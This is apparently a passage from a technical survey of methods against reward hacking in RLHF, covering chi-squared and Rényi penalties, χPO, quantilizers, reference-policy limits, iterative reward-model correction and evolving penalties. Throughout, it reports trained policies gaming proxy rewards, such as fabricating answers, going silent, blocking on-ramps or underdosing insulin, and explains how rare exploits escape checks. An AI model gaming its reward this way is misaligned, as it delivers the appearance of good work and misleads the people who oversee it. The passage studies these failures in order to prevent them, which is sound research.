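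At a chi-squared limit of 9.16, the policy is 2.31 nats from the reference and earns 1.97, close to the maximum of 2. The KL-penalized policy at the same 2.31 nats gives the exploit 29% of the time and earns −0.92. Good answers start out a thousand times as common as the exploit. Chi-squared's linear reweighting preserves most of that ratio, whereas KL's exponential reweighting erases it. Chi-squared still needs a sensible limit, as the last row shows.

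### Chi-squared preference optimization

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) built this idea into DPO. DPO's implicit reward uses log z, where z is an answer's probability ratio. The paper's method, χPO, uses z + log z instead and clips very large differences. This is equivalent to penalizing the policy by β times the sum of KL and half the chi-squared distance.

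The mixed penalty limits how much training can amplify any answer. If rewards range over R, the highest possible ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one drops from exp(R/β) under KL to about 1 + R/β. In the running example at β = 1, the mixed penalty makes the exploit 8.6 times as common, compared with 5,735 times under KL, and gives a true reward of 0.40. At β = 0.1, the exploit's share is still only 0.9% and the true reward is 1.94, while a KL-penalized policy would give the exploit almost every time.

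Huang and colleagues also proved that χPO has the main guarantee of pessimism, which is that its regret depends on how well the data cover the policy it is compared with. The proof assumes that the network can represent the best penalized policy. The constant in the regret bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The researchers also know of no way to choose the ideal β from data.

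They tested the method on the summarization data of Stiennon and colleagues with a 1-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates averaged over three training runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

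At the standard DPO setting, in the first row, the two methods tie within the error of 1 to 2 points. χPO better tolerates a poorly chosen β or too much training, partly because its penalty is stronger, since it adds the chi-squared term to the KL term at the same β. The fairest comparison is between the two methods at their best settings, and it gives only slight evidence for χPO.

### Correlated proxies

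Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reached chi-squared from a different question: what makes a proxy reasonable. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy. In a traffic simulator, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. A policy that controlled some of the cars and was trained to maximize average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps never arrived.

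Their guarantee follows in a few lines. Shift and rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and let c be their correlation. The proxy then equals c times the true reward plus √(1 − c²) times a remainder u that is uncorrelated with the true reward. Under a trained policy, the average of u can't exceed √chi-squared, by the same inequality as before. So

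true gain ≥ (1/c) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − c²) · chi-squared ) ]

with both gains in standard deviations. This holds only for policies that stay within the reference policy's support. It suggests maximizing the proxy minus λ√chi-squared, where λ is √(1 − c²) times the proxy's standard deviation.

In the running example c is 0.969. At β = 2 the guaranteed true reward is 0.39, just under the actual 0.40. With the recommended λ of 0.15, the best policy gives the exploit 2% of the time and earns 1.86. But c is below 1 only because of the exploit. Developers whose 2,000 labelled answers did not include the exploit would calculate a correlation of exactly 1 and a λ of zero, and their policy would always give the exploit.

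Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turned the guarantee into a DRO problem. Their ambiguity set contains every reward function that has correlation c with the proxy under the reference policy, and the policy maximizes its worst-case reward over that set. For rescaled rewards, the worst case is

c · (proxy gain) − √(1 − c²) · √( chi-squared − (proxy gain)² )

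Guarding against all rewards equally correlated with the proxy therefore leads exactly to a chi-squared limit. Because this formula subtracts the squared proxy gain, its penalty for movement that the proxy explains is smaller than the earlier bound's. The set does not constrain rewards for outputs the reference never produces, so the adversary can make those rewards arbitrarily low. Across five simulated environments, this method had better worst-case rewards, which it optimizes for, than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues.

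For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the limit should apply to the situations a policy reaches, not only to the actions it chooses. They tested this on a simulator of diabetes patients where the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy can give slightly less insulin at each step, which hardly changes its distribution of actions, and still let blood glucose drift far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty strength for each method.

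| Training | Diabetes simulator (thousands) | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL between actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared between actions | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL between situations and actions reached | −48.9 | same as between actions |
| Chi-squared between situations and actions reached | −47.6 | same as between actions |

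In the diabetes simulator, limiting changes in the situations the policy reaches, rather than in its actions, made a large difference, while switching from KL to chi-squared made a small one. In RLHF the two kinds of limit are the same, because each answer is a single decision. The advantage of chi-squared over KL in RLHF was 0.13, less than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The RLHF results also use a larger reward model as the true reward, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy trained for long enough could exploit that model too. Whether the limit applies to actions or situations will matter more for language models that act as agents, since a small change in each action can lead them to new situations.

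### Rényi limits

A limit on Rényi divergence of order a gives a similar policy, with each ratio proportional to max(0, r̂(y) − t)^(1/(a − 1)). At order 2, this is the linear rule from the chi-squared limit. Zhang and colleagues proved that a fixed Rényi budget bounds the average proxy reward for some heavy-tailed proxies where a KL budget doesn't. Their result doesn't bound the true reward.

Their experiments began with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy and a stronger gold model. They raised the absolute value of each proxy score to the power 1, 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which preserves the ranking of answers and stretches the extremes. With the stretched scores and a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference policy, whereas with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10 it rose and levelled off.

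In a further experiment, a policy attacked an 8-billion-parameter reward model and could produce any string of tokens, meaningful or not. With a KL penalty, the attacked model's score kept rising while a separate reward model's score began to fall. With Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, both scores rose and leveled off together.

Every run in the first experiment used a penalty coefficient of 1. Rényi divergence never falls as its order rises, so the higher-order runs also had a stronger penalty, and a KL run with a larger coefficient might have avoided the collapse. The formula for the ratios still gives a reason to expect the penalties to differ in shape as well as strength, because the KL policy multiplies an extreme score's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, while the Rényi policy's factor grows as a power.

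### Quantilizers

As the order a grows without limit, the power 1/(a − 1) shrinks to zero and every answer above the threshold gets the same multiplier. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, called the resulting policy a quantilizer. It ranks the reference policy's outputs by proxy reward and samples at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, motivates it with the example of an agent that follows its instruction to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

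A quantilizer makes no output more than 1/q times as common as it was. For any harm h(y) ≥ 0, including the amount by which the proxy overrates an answer,

E_quantilizer[h] ≤ (1/q) · E_π₀[h]

because each term of the average grows by at most that factor. The bound needs no assumption about how large the rarest harms are. No other policy with the same cap on its ratios has a higher average proxy reward, since the quantilizer gives the full multiplier to the best-scoring outputs. Operations researchers use the same cap to define an ambiguity set, whose worst case is the average loss over the worst fraction q of outcomes, called conditional value-at-risk.

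| q | Good answers | Exploit | KL (nats) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 2.3 | 1.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 1.93 |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 6.9 | 1.30 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 1 | 9.2 | −5 |

With q = 0.01, the policy moves almost as far in KL as the one trained at β = 1, but it scores 1.93, compared with −2.48 for the β = 1 policy. Best-of-10 sampling has the same cap as q = 0.1 but scores only 1.30, because it still gives an ordinary answer whenever all ten draws are ordinary.

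With the cap, a sample that contains no exploits can also give a useful bound on the policy's exploit rate. If people check 2,000 answers from the reference policy and find no exploits, they can be 95% confident that its exploit rate is below 0.15%. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then produce exploits at most 1.5% of the time, whereas another policy with the same KL divergence from the reference policy, 2.3 nats, could produce them 46% of the time. These figures assume that the checkers would recognize an exploit.

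Running a quantilizer takes no training, but it takes many samples, at least 1/q for every output. The cap also has to apply to the whole output, because an agent that quantilizes each of 20 successive decisions at q = 0.1 could make a particular sequence of decisions 10²⁰ times as common as it was under the base distribution. A small q is again dangerous, so developers still have to guess how rare the worst exploits are.

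### Outputs that the limit forbids

As in an ambiguity set, a finite KL or chi-squared limit excludes anything that is impossible under the reference policy, but a total variation limit doesn't. Cohen and colleagues proved that under a total variation limit, only actions that maximize the proxy become more probable, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy. In the running example, a total variation limit of 0.14, which is how far the policy at β = 2 is from the reference policy, would let training raise the exploit's share to 14%. The true reward would then be −0.51, compared with 0.40 at β = 2.

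Every string has some probability under a language model, so developers would have to set a threshold and forbid whatever the reference policy would rarely write. A threshold on whole answers is too strict, because almost any long text, even ordinary text, is extremely improbable. A threshold on single tokens is too loose, because a 100-token exploit with a total probability of 1 in 10,000 could consist of tokens that each had a 91% chance. BSPO, which works on single tokens, had a lower peak than plain PPO in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues.

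### Good answers beyond the limit

All of these limits depend on how common an answer was under the reference policy, so they treat a rare excellent answer the same as a rare exploit. Suppose the proxy is right in the running example and the rare answer is worth 10. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would give it once in a thousand answers and earn 2.01 on average, while a policy that always gave it would earn 10. Wang and colleagues criticize reference-based limits in general for this, and add that such limits postpone the harder question of what the policy should optimize.

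Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, tried to set how strict the limit should be for each prompt. They reweight sampled answers without training the policy, using a penalty that can vary between KL and chi-squared. For each prompt, they estimate how the proxy scores are distributed near the maximum. They select aggressively if very few answers score near the maximum, which they call a light tail, and cautiously if many do. They report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

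Their definition of a tail differs from the one behind the argument about unbounded rewards. In the running example, only one answer in 10,000 has the top score. Their definition counts this as a light tail and a reason to be aggressive, but that answer is the exploit. The spread of the proxy scores isn't enough to determine whether the top ones are correct.

### A limit is only as safe as its reference

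Cohen and colleagues raise an objection that applies even to a strict limit. The reference policy is itself a model trained to imitate people, and the developers trust the people rather than the model. Suppose careful human writers never fabricate an answer, but the model that imitates them does so once in 10,000 times. The model is a close imitation, with a KL divergence from the writers to the model of only 0.0001 nats. If the policy stays identical to the model, the KL divergence from the policy to the model is zero, but the KL divergence from the policy to the writers is infinite, because the policy sometimes fabricates answers and the writers never do. Training can amplify that behaviour.

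This gap provably never closes for an idealized imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the human data and gives shorter programs more weight. Some of these programs behave like the humans until an unprecedented event, then maximize the reward. No past data can rule them out, so they keep some weight. A policy can therefore wait for such an event and then collect nearly maximal reward. This raises its KL divergence from the imitator by little more than the number of bits needed to describe the event, the reward function and the target score. More data lengthens the description of the simplest unprecedented event, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

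No real model is such an imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on Mixtral, an open language model. The policy played a teacher in a conversation of 256 tokens, and its reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, as scored by a small classifier. Its total budget was 10 or 20 nats. The policy learned to say nothing, since an empty exchange got a neutral score of 0.5. It used most of its budget early in the conversation to establish the silence, and needed almost none to continue it.

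GPT-3.5 judged the unmodified model's conversations better than the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time. A KL budget of 10 nats lets a policy always do something its reference model does only once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher answers a worried student with repeated silence in even one in 22,000 human conversations, so the policy had probably moved further from human behavior than from the model's.

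Lengthening the conversation at the same total KL budget lowered the KL per token, but the share of silent replies stayed the same at 10 nats and grew at 20. This is another reason to limit the total KL. The experiment used only seven runs, one of which the researchers discarded because it had learned too little. It supports the claim that a small KL is enough for a policy to steer a language model into simple behaviour that people would avoid. But silence is a mild failure, so the experiment doesn't test whether catastrophic strategies need as little KL.

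Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model of the humans that is still plausible. If the true model is among the plausible ones, any policy within a given KL budget of this reference is also within that budget of the humans. The lowest probabilities add up to less than one, and the system uses the remainder to ask a person for help, which it needs less often as it learns. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues also accept that keeping a system close to what people might do could limit how far it surpasses them.

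## Re-estimating the reward as the policy moves

A limit on how far the policy moves keeps it where the reward model has data, but also rules out good answers further away. Developers can allow more movement if they train the policy a short distance, correct the reward model's scores for the answers the policy now gives, and continue from there. Any ambiguity set or limit then only has to cover the shift from one round of training instead of the whole run.

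### One round of the loop

1. Train the policy against the current reward model until it reaches a limit, such as a KL divergence or a number of updates.
2. Sample answers from the new policy.
3. Correct the reward model so that it scores those answers accurately.
4. Make the new policy the reference for the KL penalty.
5. Start again from the first step.

In the running example, the policy trained at β = 2 gives the exploit 1.25% of the time. It takes a sample of about 240 of its answers to have a 95% chance of including an exploit, compared with 30,000 from the original reference policy. Suppose people label such a sample, the reward model learns the exploit's true reward of −5, and the developers then train a second stage at β = 1.

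| Second stage at β = 1 | Good answers | Exploit | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward corrected, reference moved | 0.690 | 0.00003 | 1.38 |
| Reward corrected, original reference | 0.451 | less than 0.000001 | 0.90 |
| Reward not corrected, original reference | 0.192 | 0.573 | −2.48 |
| Reward not corrected, reference moved | 0.006 | 0.991 | −4.94 |

Moving the reference preserves the first stage's gains, which is why the first row beats the second, but it also preserves the first stage's mistakes. In the last row, the exploit starts the second stage at 1.25% instead of 0.01%, and the penalty no longer counts that increase, so moving the reference is safe only if the correction worked.

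Within the loop, developers can correct the reward model after every update or only a few times in a run. They can pay for new labels or reuse the old ones. If they collect new comparisons, they can train on all of them or only on the latest, and they can continue from the latest policy or restart from the original one.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

The cheapest correction uses no new labels. Ackermann and colleagues call their version off-policy corrected reward modeling. It addresses the inconsistency they find in ordinary RLHF, where even unlimited comparisons from the reference policy lead to the wrong reward model once the policy has moved. Write L_π(θ) for the average comparison loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs of answers from policy π. If θ₀ minimizes L_π₀ and θ* minimizes L_π, then by definition

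L_π(θ₀) ≥ L_π(θ*)

The two sides are equal at the first update, when π is still π₀, but they usually differ afterward. Later updates then follow a direction computed from the wrong reward model, so training may not reach the best policy however long it runs.

The remedy is to weight each recorded comparison by w, the product of its two answers' importance weights, and to minimize the average of −w · log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). In expectation this equals the loss on pairs from the current policy. If the loss never exceeds C and no weight exceeds W, then with probability at least 1 − δ the weighted estimate θ̃ from N comparisons satisfies

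L_π(θ̃) − L_π(θ*) ≤ 4W · 𝓡 + W · C · √( 2 log(2/δ) / N )

where 𝓡 measures how easily this type of reward model fits random labels. It shrinks as N grows, and so does the second term.

The factor W makes the bound weak in practice. The language-model experiments used about 278,000 comparisons, which at δ = 0.05 makes the second term 0.005 · W · C. The left-hand side can't exceed C, so the bound is informative only if W is below about 190, but in the running example at β = 1, a pair of exploits has a weight of 33 million.

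Retraining the reward model after every update would take too long, so Ackermann and colleagues retrained it after every 100,000 sampled answers. Each time, they also moved the reference for the KL penalty to the current policy and reset PPO's value network, which predicts the reward for a prompt. They tested the method on summaries and short chatbot answers, using open Pythia and Qwen models. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled the training data and scored the results. The table gives the share of answers that the gold model scored higher than the reference answers.

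| Policy and task | Ordinary training | Corrected reward, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three random seeds, and the others are single runs. The gains on chatbot answers are small. With GPT-4.1 nano, a commercial language model, as both labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Retraining the reward model twice lengthened a run from 549 to 653 minutes. In a longer run, the win rate was 74.4% after four stages and 74.9% after five, so the gains were levelling off.

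### What produced the gain

The method combines three changes. Ackermann and colleagues also tested them separately on summarization with the 1-billion-parameter model, using one run per change.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value network reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with only the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

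Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points. The retrained reward model adds at most 4.2 points. The standard deviation of the win rate between seeds was 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the full method, so part of the 4.2 could be chance. Moving the reference amounts to weakening the KL penalty, and lowering β in ordinary PPO also improved the gold score, though not to the level of the full method.

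The weights were nearly equal. To control the variance, the researchers capped each weight at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001, so the largest possible weight is 10^0.001, or about 1.002. A comparison that the new policy is e¹⁰⁰ times less likely to produce still has a weight of 0.90. They describe the exponent as roughly taking a geometric mean of the per-token ratios, but for two answers of 106 tokens each, that would require an exponent of 1/212, or about 0.005. Their smaller exponent makes the weights even more equal.

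Suppose one of the 1,000 labelled comparisons in the running example pits an exploit against an ordinary answer. At β = 1, the unmodified weights would give that comparison 89% of the total weight, so the reward model would have to learn from it. The flattened weights give it 0.5% more weight than a comparison of two ordinary answers.

In a separate comparison, larger exponents, up to 0.03, gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3% with no clear trend, compared with 64.4% for PPO. The ablations do not include retraining the reward model with equal weights. That run would show whether the weights matter, or whether a second reward model helps because its random errors differ from those the policy has already learned to exploit.

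### Reweighting in materials design

Scientists who design molecules and materials face the same difficulty. Measuring a candidate is slow, so they train a regression model, called an oracle, on existing measurements and search for candidates that it rates highly. The search moves away from the measured candidates into regions where the oracle is unreliable. In *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020) proposed autofocusing, which retrains the oracle on reweighted data at every step of the search.

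"Autofocused oracles for model-based design" describes the problem as a game between two players with different goals. The search distribution is updated to raise the oracle's predicted chance of meeting a target, and the oracle is updated to reduce its average error in that prediction on the current candidates, called the oracle gap. If the average KL divergence between the oracle's predicted distributions and the true ones is at most ε, the gap is at most √(ε/2), so a divergence of 0.02 nats limits the gap to 0.1. The gap can't be estimated directly until the candidates are measured.

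Autofocusing was motivated partly by protein engineering, but its realistic test was on superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance below a critical temperature. A model fitted to 21,263 known materials served as the truth, and the training data were simulated to resemble the 80% of materials with the lowest critical temperatures. Autofocusing raised the median true critical temperature of the selected designs for all six search methods, by 8 to 33 kelvin. For one method that also limits how far the search moves from the training data, the median rose from 51.5 to 76.4 kelvin, and the share of designs better than anything in the training data rose from 0.11% to 3.8%.

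The design experiments are stronger evidence for reweighting than the summarization result. They raised the weights to the power 0.2, which turns a weight of 1,000 into 4.0, whereas the power 0.001 turns it into 1.007. Each material is a list of 81 numbers and the search distribution is a normal curve, so the ratios stay manageable. By contrast, the weight for a 100-token answer is a product of 100 ratios, and the effective sample size soon falls to almost nothing. Fannjiang and Listgarten recommend combining autofocusing with a limit on how far the search moves.

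### New labels over several rounds

If the old comparisons don't cover the new answers, developers have to collect more. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published by Anthropic in 2022, described an early version of this process for large language models. The developers trained the best policy they could, paid workers to compare its answers, added those comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies on the larger set. They deployed snapshots from several stages of training at once, because a trained policy's answers are less varied and would have made the dataset narrow.

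They also ran a controlled test of whether the new data helped because there was more of it or because it came from better policies. They trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from the original collection and another on the same number, split equally between that collection, best-of-several samples and the trained policies. The workers clearly preferred the second policy. The new comparisons were also harder to learn from. The final reward model's predictions matched people's preferences on 74% of the original comparisons, 70% of those between best-of-several samples and 67% of those from trained policies. The workers' ratings of the policies still didn't match the reward model's predictions.

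Meta's LLaMA-2 project used a similar loop. Neither company had released its full data and training details, so *RLHF Workflow* (2024) later provided an open recipe.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured over-optimization across four rounds. They used a policy with about 400 million parameters and reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled 1,000 prompts per round. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), so the policies moved hundreds of nats in KL divergence.

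The first round's policy had a gold score below zero beyond about 200 nats. After four rounds, the gold score stayed positive at that distance, even for reward models trained only on the latest round's comparisons. Those models had no more data than the first one, so the source of the data mattered as well as the amount. Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats, though by the fourth round this used four times as much data. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds did no better than using the latest one, at least for the smaller models. Gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

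Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, the policy over-optimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the next two. They attribute this to lost variety, since a policy that nearly always gives the same kind of answer seldom samples a better one for training to reinforce. In the running example, the formula for π* predicts a full recovery even from the policy trained at β = 1, but the formula assumes that training finds the exact optimum.

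This seems to contradict the summarization experiments of Ackermann and colleagues, where moving the reference helped. The difference is probably how far each policy had moved when the next round began. The summarization runs used a KL penalty of 0.05, 500 times as strong, so their policies would have been less damaged at the start of the next round. A developer who isn't sure the current policy is undamaged has a good reason to restart.

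*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) shortened the rounds until the loop was almost continuous. The researchers compared four methods with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The offline method collects all its comparisons from the starting policy. The periodic method retrains everything after every 25,600 comparisons. The online method updates both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. The fourth method does the same, but also uses the reward model's uncertainty to choose which answers to compare. It needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the offline method's result with 200,000. The researchers extrapolate to a thousandfold gain in data efficiency at a million comparisons.

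Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal of every sampled answer. They also penalized movement away from a running average of the policy's recent parameters, so the reference moves continuously. Re-estimating the reward more often gives better results, but retraining from scratch each time takes a lot of compute, which incremental updates avoid. Ackermann and colleagues instead found that retraining every 100,000 samples beat retraining every 25,000, but they suspected the cause was PPO's value network, which is inaccurate just after each reset.

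The DeepMind experiments used a simulator based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro both to generate all the choices and to evaluate the final policies, so a policy that exploited the simulator would have counted as an improvement.

*Cooper* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring accuracy on mathematics problems. With a fixed reward model, accuracy collapsed around step 120, from 58% to below 52%, while the training reward rose to nearly its maximum of 1. With a reward model updated alongside the policy, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%. The update prevented the collapse but barely improved on the best accuracy reached with the fixed model.

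To save on labels, *AERO* (2026) sends a pair of answers to a human or other trusted judge only when an ensemble of reward models disagrees about it. The ensemble labels the remaining pairs. Its labels train the policy but never the reward models, which would otherwise learn from their own mistakes. As with pessimistic ensembles, an exploit that every member overrates causes no disagreement, so AERO doesn't send it to the judge.

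### When repeated retraining settles

A loop of this kind might converge, or it might never settle. *Performative Prediction* gives a condition for convergence in the general case, where a model θ produces the data distribution D(θ) on which developers train the next model. The condition uses three constants. The sensitivity s limits how much the data change with the model, so that the Wasserstein distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most s times the distance between θ and θ′. The smoothness b limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change. The curvature c is the least amount by which the loss curves upward.

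If two models are a distance d apart, their data distributions differ by at most s·d, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most b·s·d. When the curvature is at least c, this moves the minimum by at most b·s·d/c, so retraining both models leaves them at most (s·b/c)·d apart. If s < c/b, each round of retraining brings the models closer together, and every starting point leads to the same stable model, which retraining no longer changes. For example, if s·b/c = 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance at least a thousandfold.

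For RLHF, θ is the reward model and D(θ) contains the judged answers of the policy trained against it. The KL penalty controls how sensitive D(θ) is to changes in θ. In the running example, raising the exploit's score from 8 to 10 increases its share from 0.5% to 1.3% at β = 2, but from 15% to 57% at β = 1. A stronger penalty therefore makes each round safer and the loop more stable.

The theorem doesn't cover real reward models, because a neural network's loss isn't strongly convex. Without any one of the theorem's conditions, retraining can fail to converge. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence for non-convex losses under a different assumption about how the data respond to the model.

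The policy may also respond abruptly to a new reward model. *Performative Prediction* gives the example of a prediction between 0 and 1 where the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. A reward model could cycle similarly if developers retrain it from scratch on only the latest comparisons. When the policy gives the exploit often in one round, the reward model learns to score it low and the next policy avoids it. The following round's comparisons then contain no examples of the exploit, so the new reward model overrates it again. Keeping the comparisons from every round breaks the cycle. Wolf and colleagues saw no such cycle when they used only the latest data, but they ran only four rounds.

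The loop can also include an ambiguity set. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* proves that repeated retraining converges to a neighbourhood of a stable point when the set is re-centred. Re-centring also allows a smaller radius. In the running example, the corrected second-stage policy is 0.48 nats from the first-stage policy but 1.00 nats from the original reference.

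### Stable but bad

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but another model that produces different data may be better. *Performative Prediction* proves that the two are close if the loss isn't very steep. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show that this guarantee can be too weak to be useful. In a version of their example, the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, the data point is z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ converges to 0, as the theorem guarantees. But a deployed model's loss on the data it produces is θ²/2 − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ², which is highest at 0, so each retraining increases this loss and θ converges to the worst model.

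In RLHF, the likely cause of a bad stable point is an answer that the reward model underrates. Training makes overrated answers more common, so they turn up in the next sample and people can correct their scores, but it makes underrated answers rarer and so less likely to be corrected. Suppose the reward model scores good answers at −10 and the exploit correctly at −5. At β = 1, the policy gives a good answer about 5 times in a million, so 2,000 new answers have a 1% chance of including one. If the reward model learns only from the new samples, nothing corrects the low score, and the policy gives ordinary answers indefinitely.

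Online algorithms can avoid this with optimism. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an algorithm that fits the reward model to the comparisons, with a bonus for reward functions under which the policy could score higher. The policy then tries answers that might be good, and people label them. It will also try more exploits, so optimism suits a loop in which people check the answers before anyone relies on them.

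### Errors the loop can miss or catch too late

The loop depends on the labellers' judgement. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer the exploit to a good answer because the fabrication is convincing. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the corrected reward model will score the exploit about 0.4 above a good answer, however many comparisons it is trained on. At β = 1, optimizing against this reward multiplies the exploit's odds against a good answer by 1.5 relative to the reference policy. If the reference stays fixed, later rounds don't raise the odds further, but if it is reset to the latest policy every round, the odds grow 58-fold in ten rounds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns of a similar outcome, in which the policy and the evaluator converge on a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

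Retraining on known exploits may not be enough even if the judges recognize them. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write counselling replies and, separately, short stories. When they trained against the reward model alone, scores on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. The share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic".

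The Dynalize method leaves the reward model unchanged and adds penalties. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 sampled answers with their scores and describes at most one new bad habit that the reward model seems to reward. A second language model then checks every answer for all the habits listed so far and subtracts 0.5 for each one it finds. The final benchmark score rose from 3.37 to 3.80 for counselling and from 54.8 to 60.5 for stories. When the researchers instead retrained the reward model on the habits Dynalize had found, the policy still learned to exploit it, and adding the penalties to the retrained model still helped.

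The penalties, like new labels, come only after the behaviour appears. Replies beginning with "Okay" spread as fast under Dynalize as without it until the penalty for them took effect. Baldo and colleagues require a habit to appear for at least two of the 16 sampled prompts. An exploit that occurs in 1.25% of answers would meet that condition in about 6% of checks. One that occurs in 0.1% of answers would have a 2% chance of meeting it even once in a run's 40 checks. Missing rare behaviour is acceptable for verbal habits, which do harm only when they are common, but not for a rare answer that is dangerous every time.

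During training, a bad answer may waste only the time needed to label it. The danger is greater if the policy acts in the world while it learns, or if developers release it between rounds. Even if 2,000 checked answers contain no exploit, the exploit rate could be as high as 0.15%, and one more round limited to 0.5 nats could raise it to 14% before the next check.
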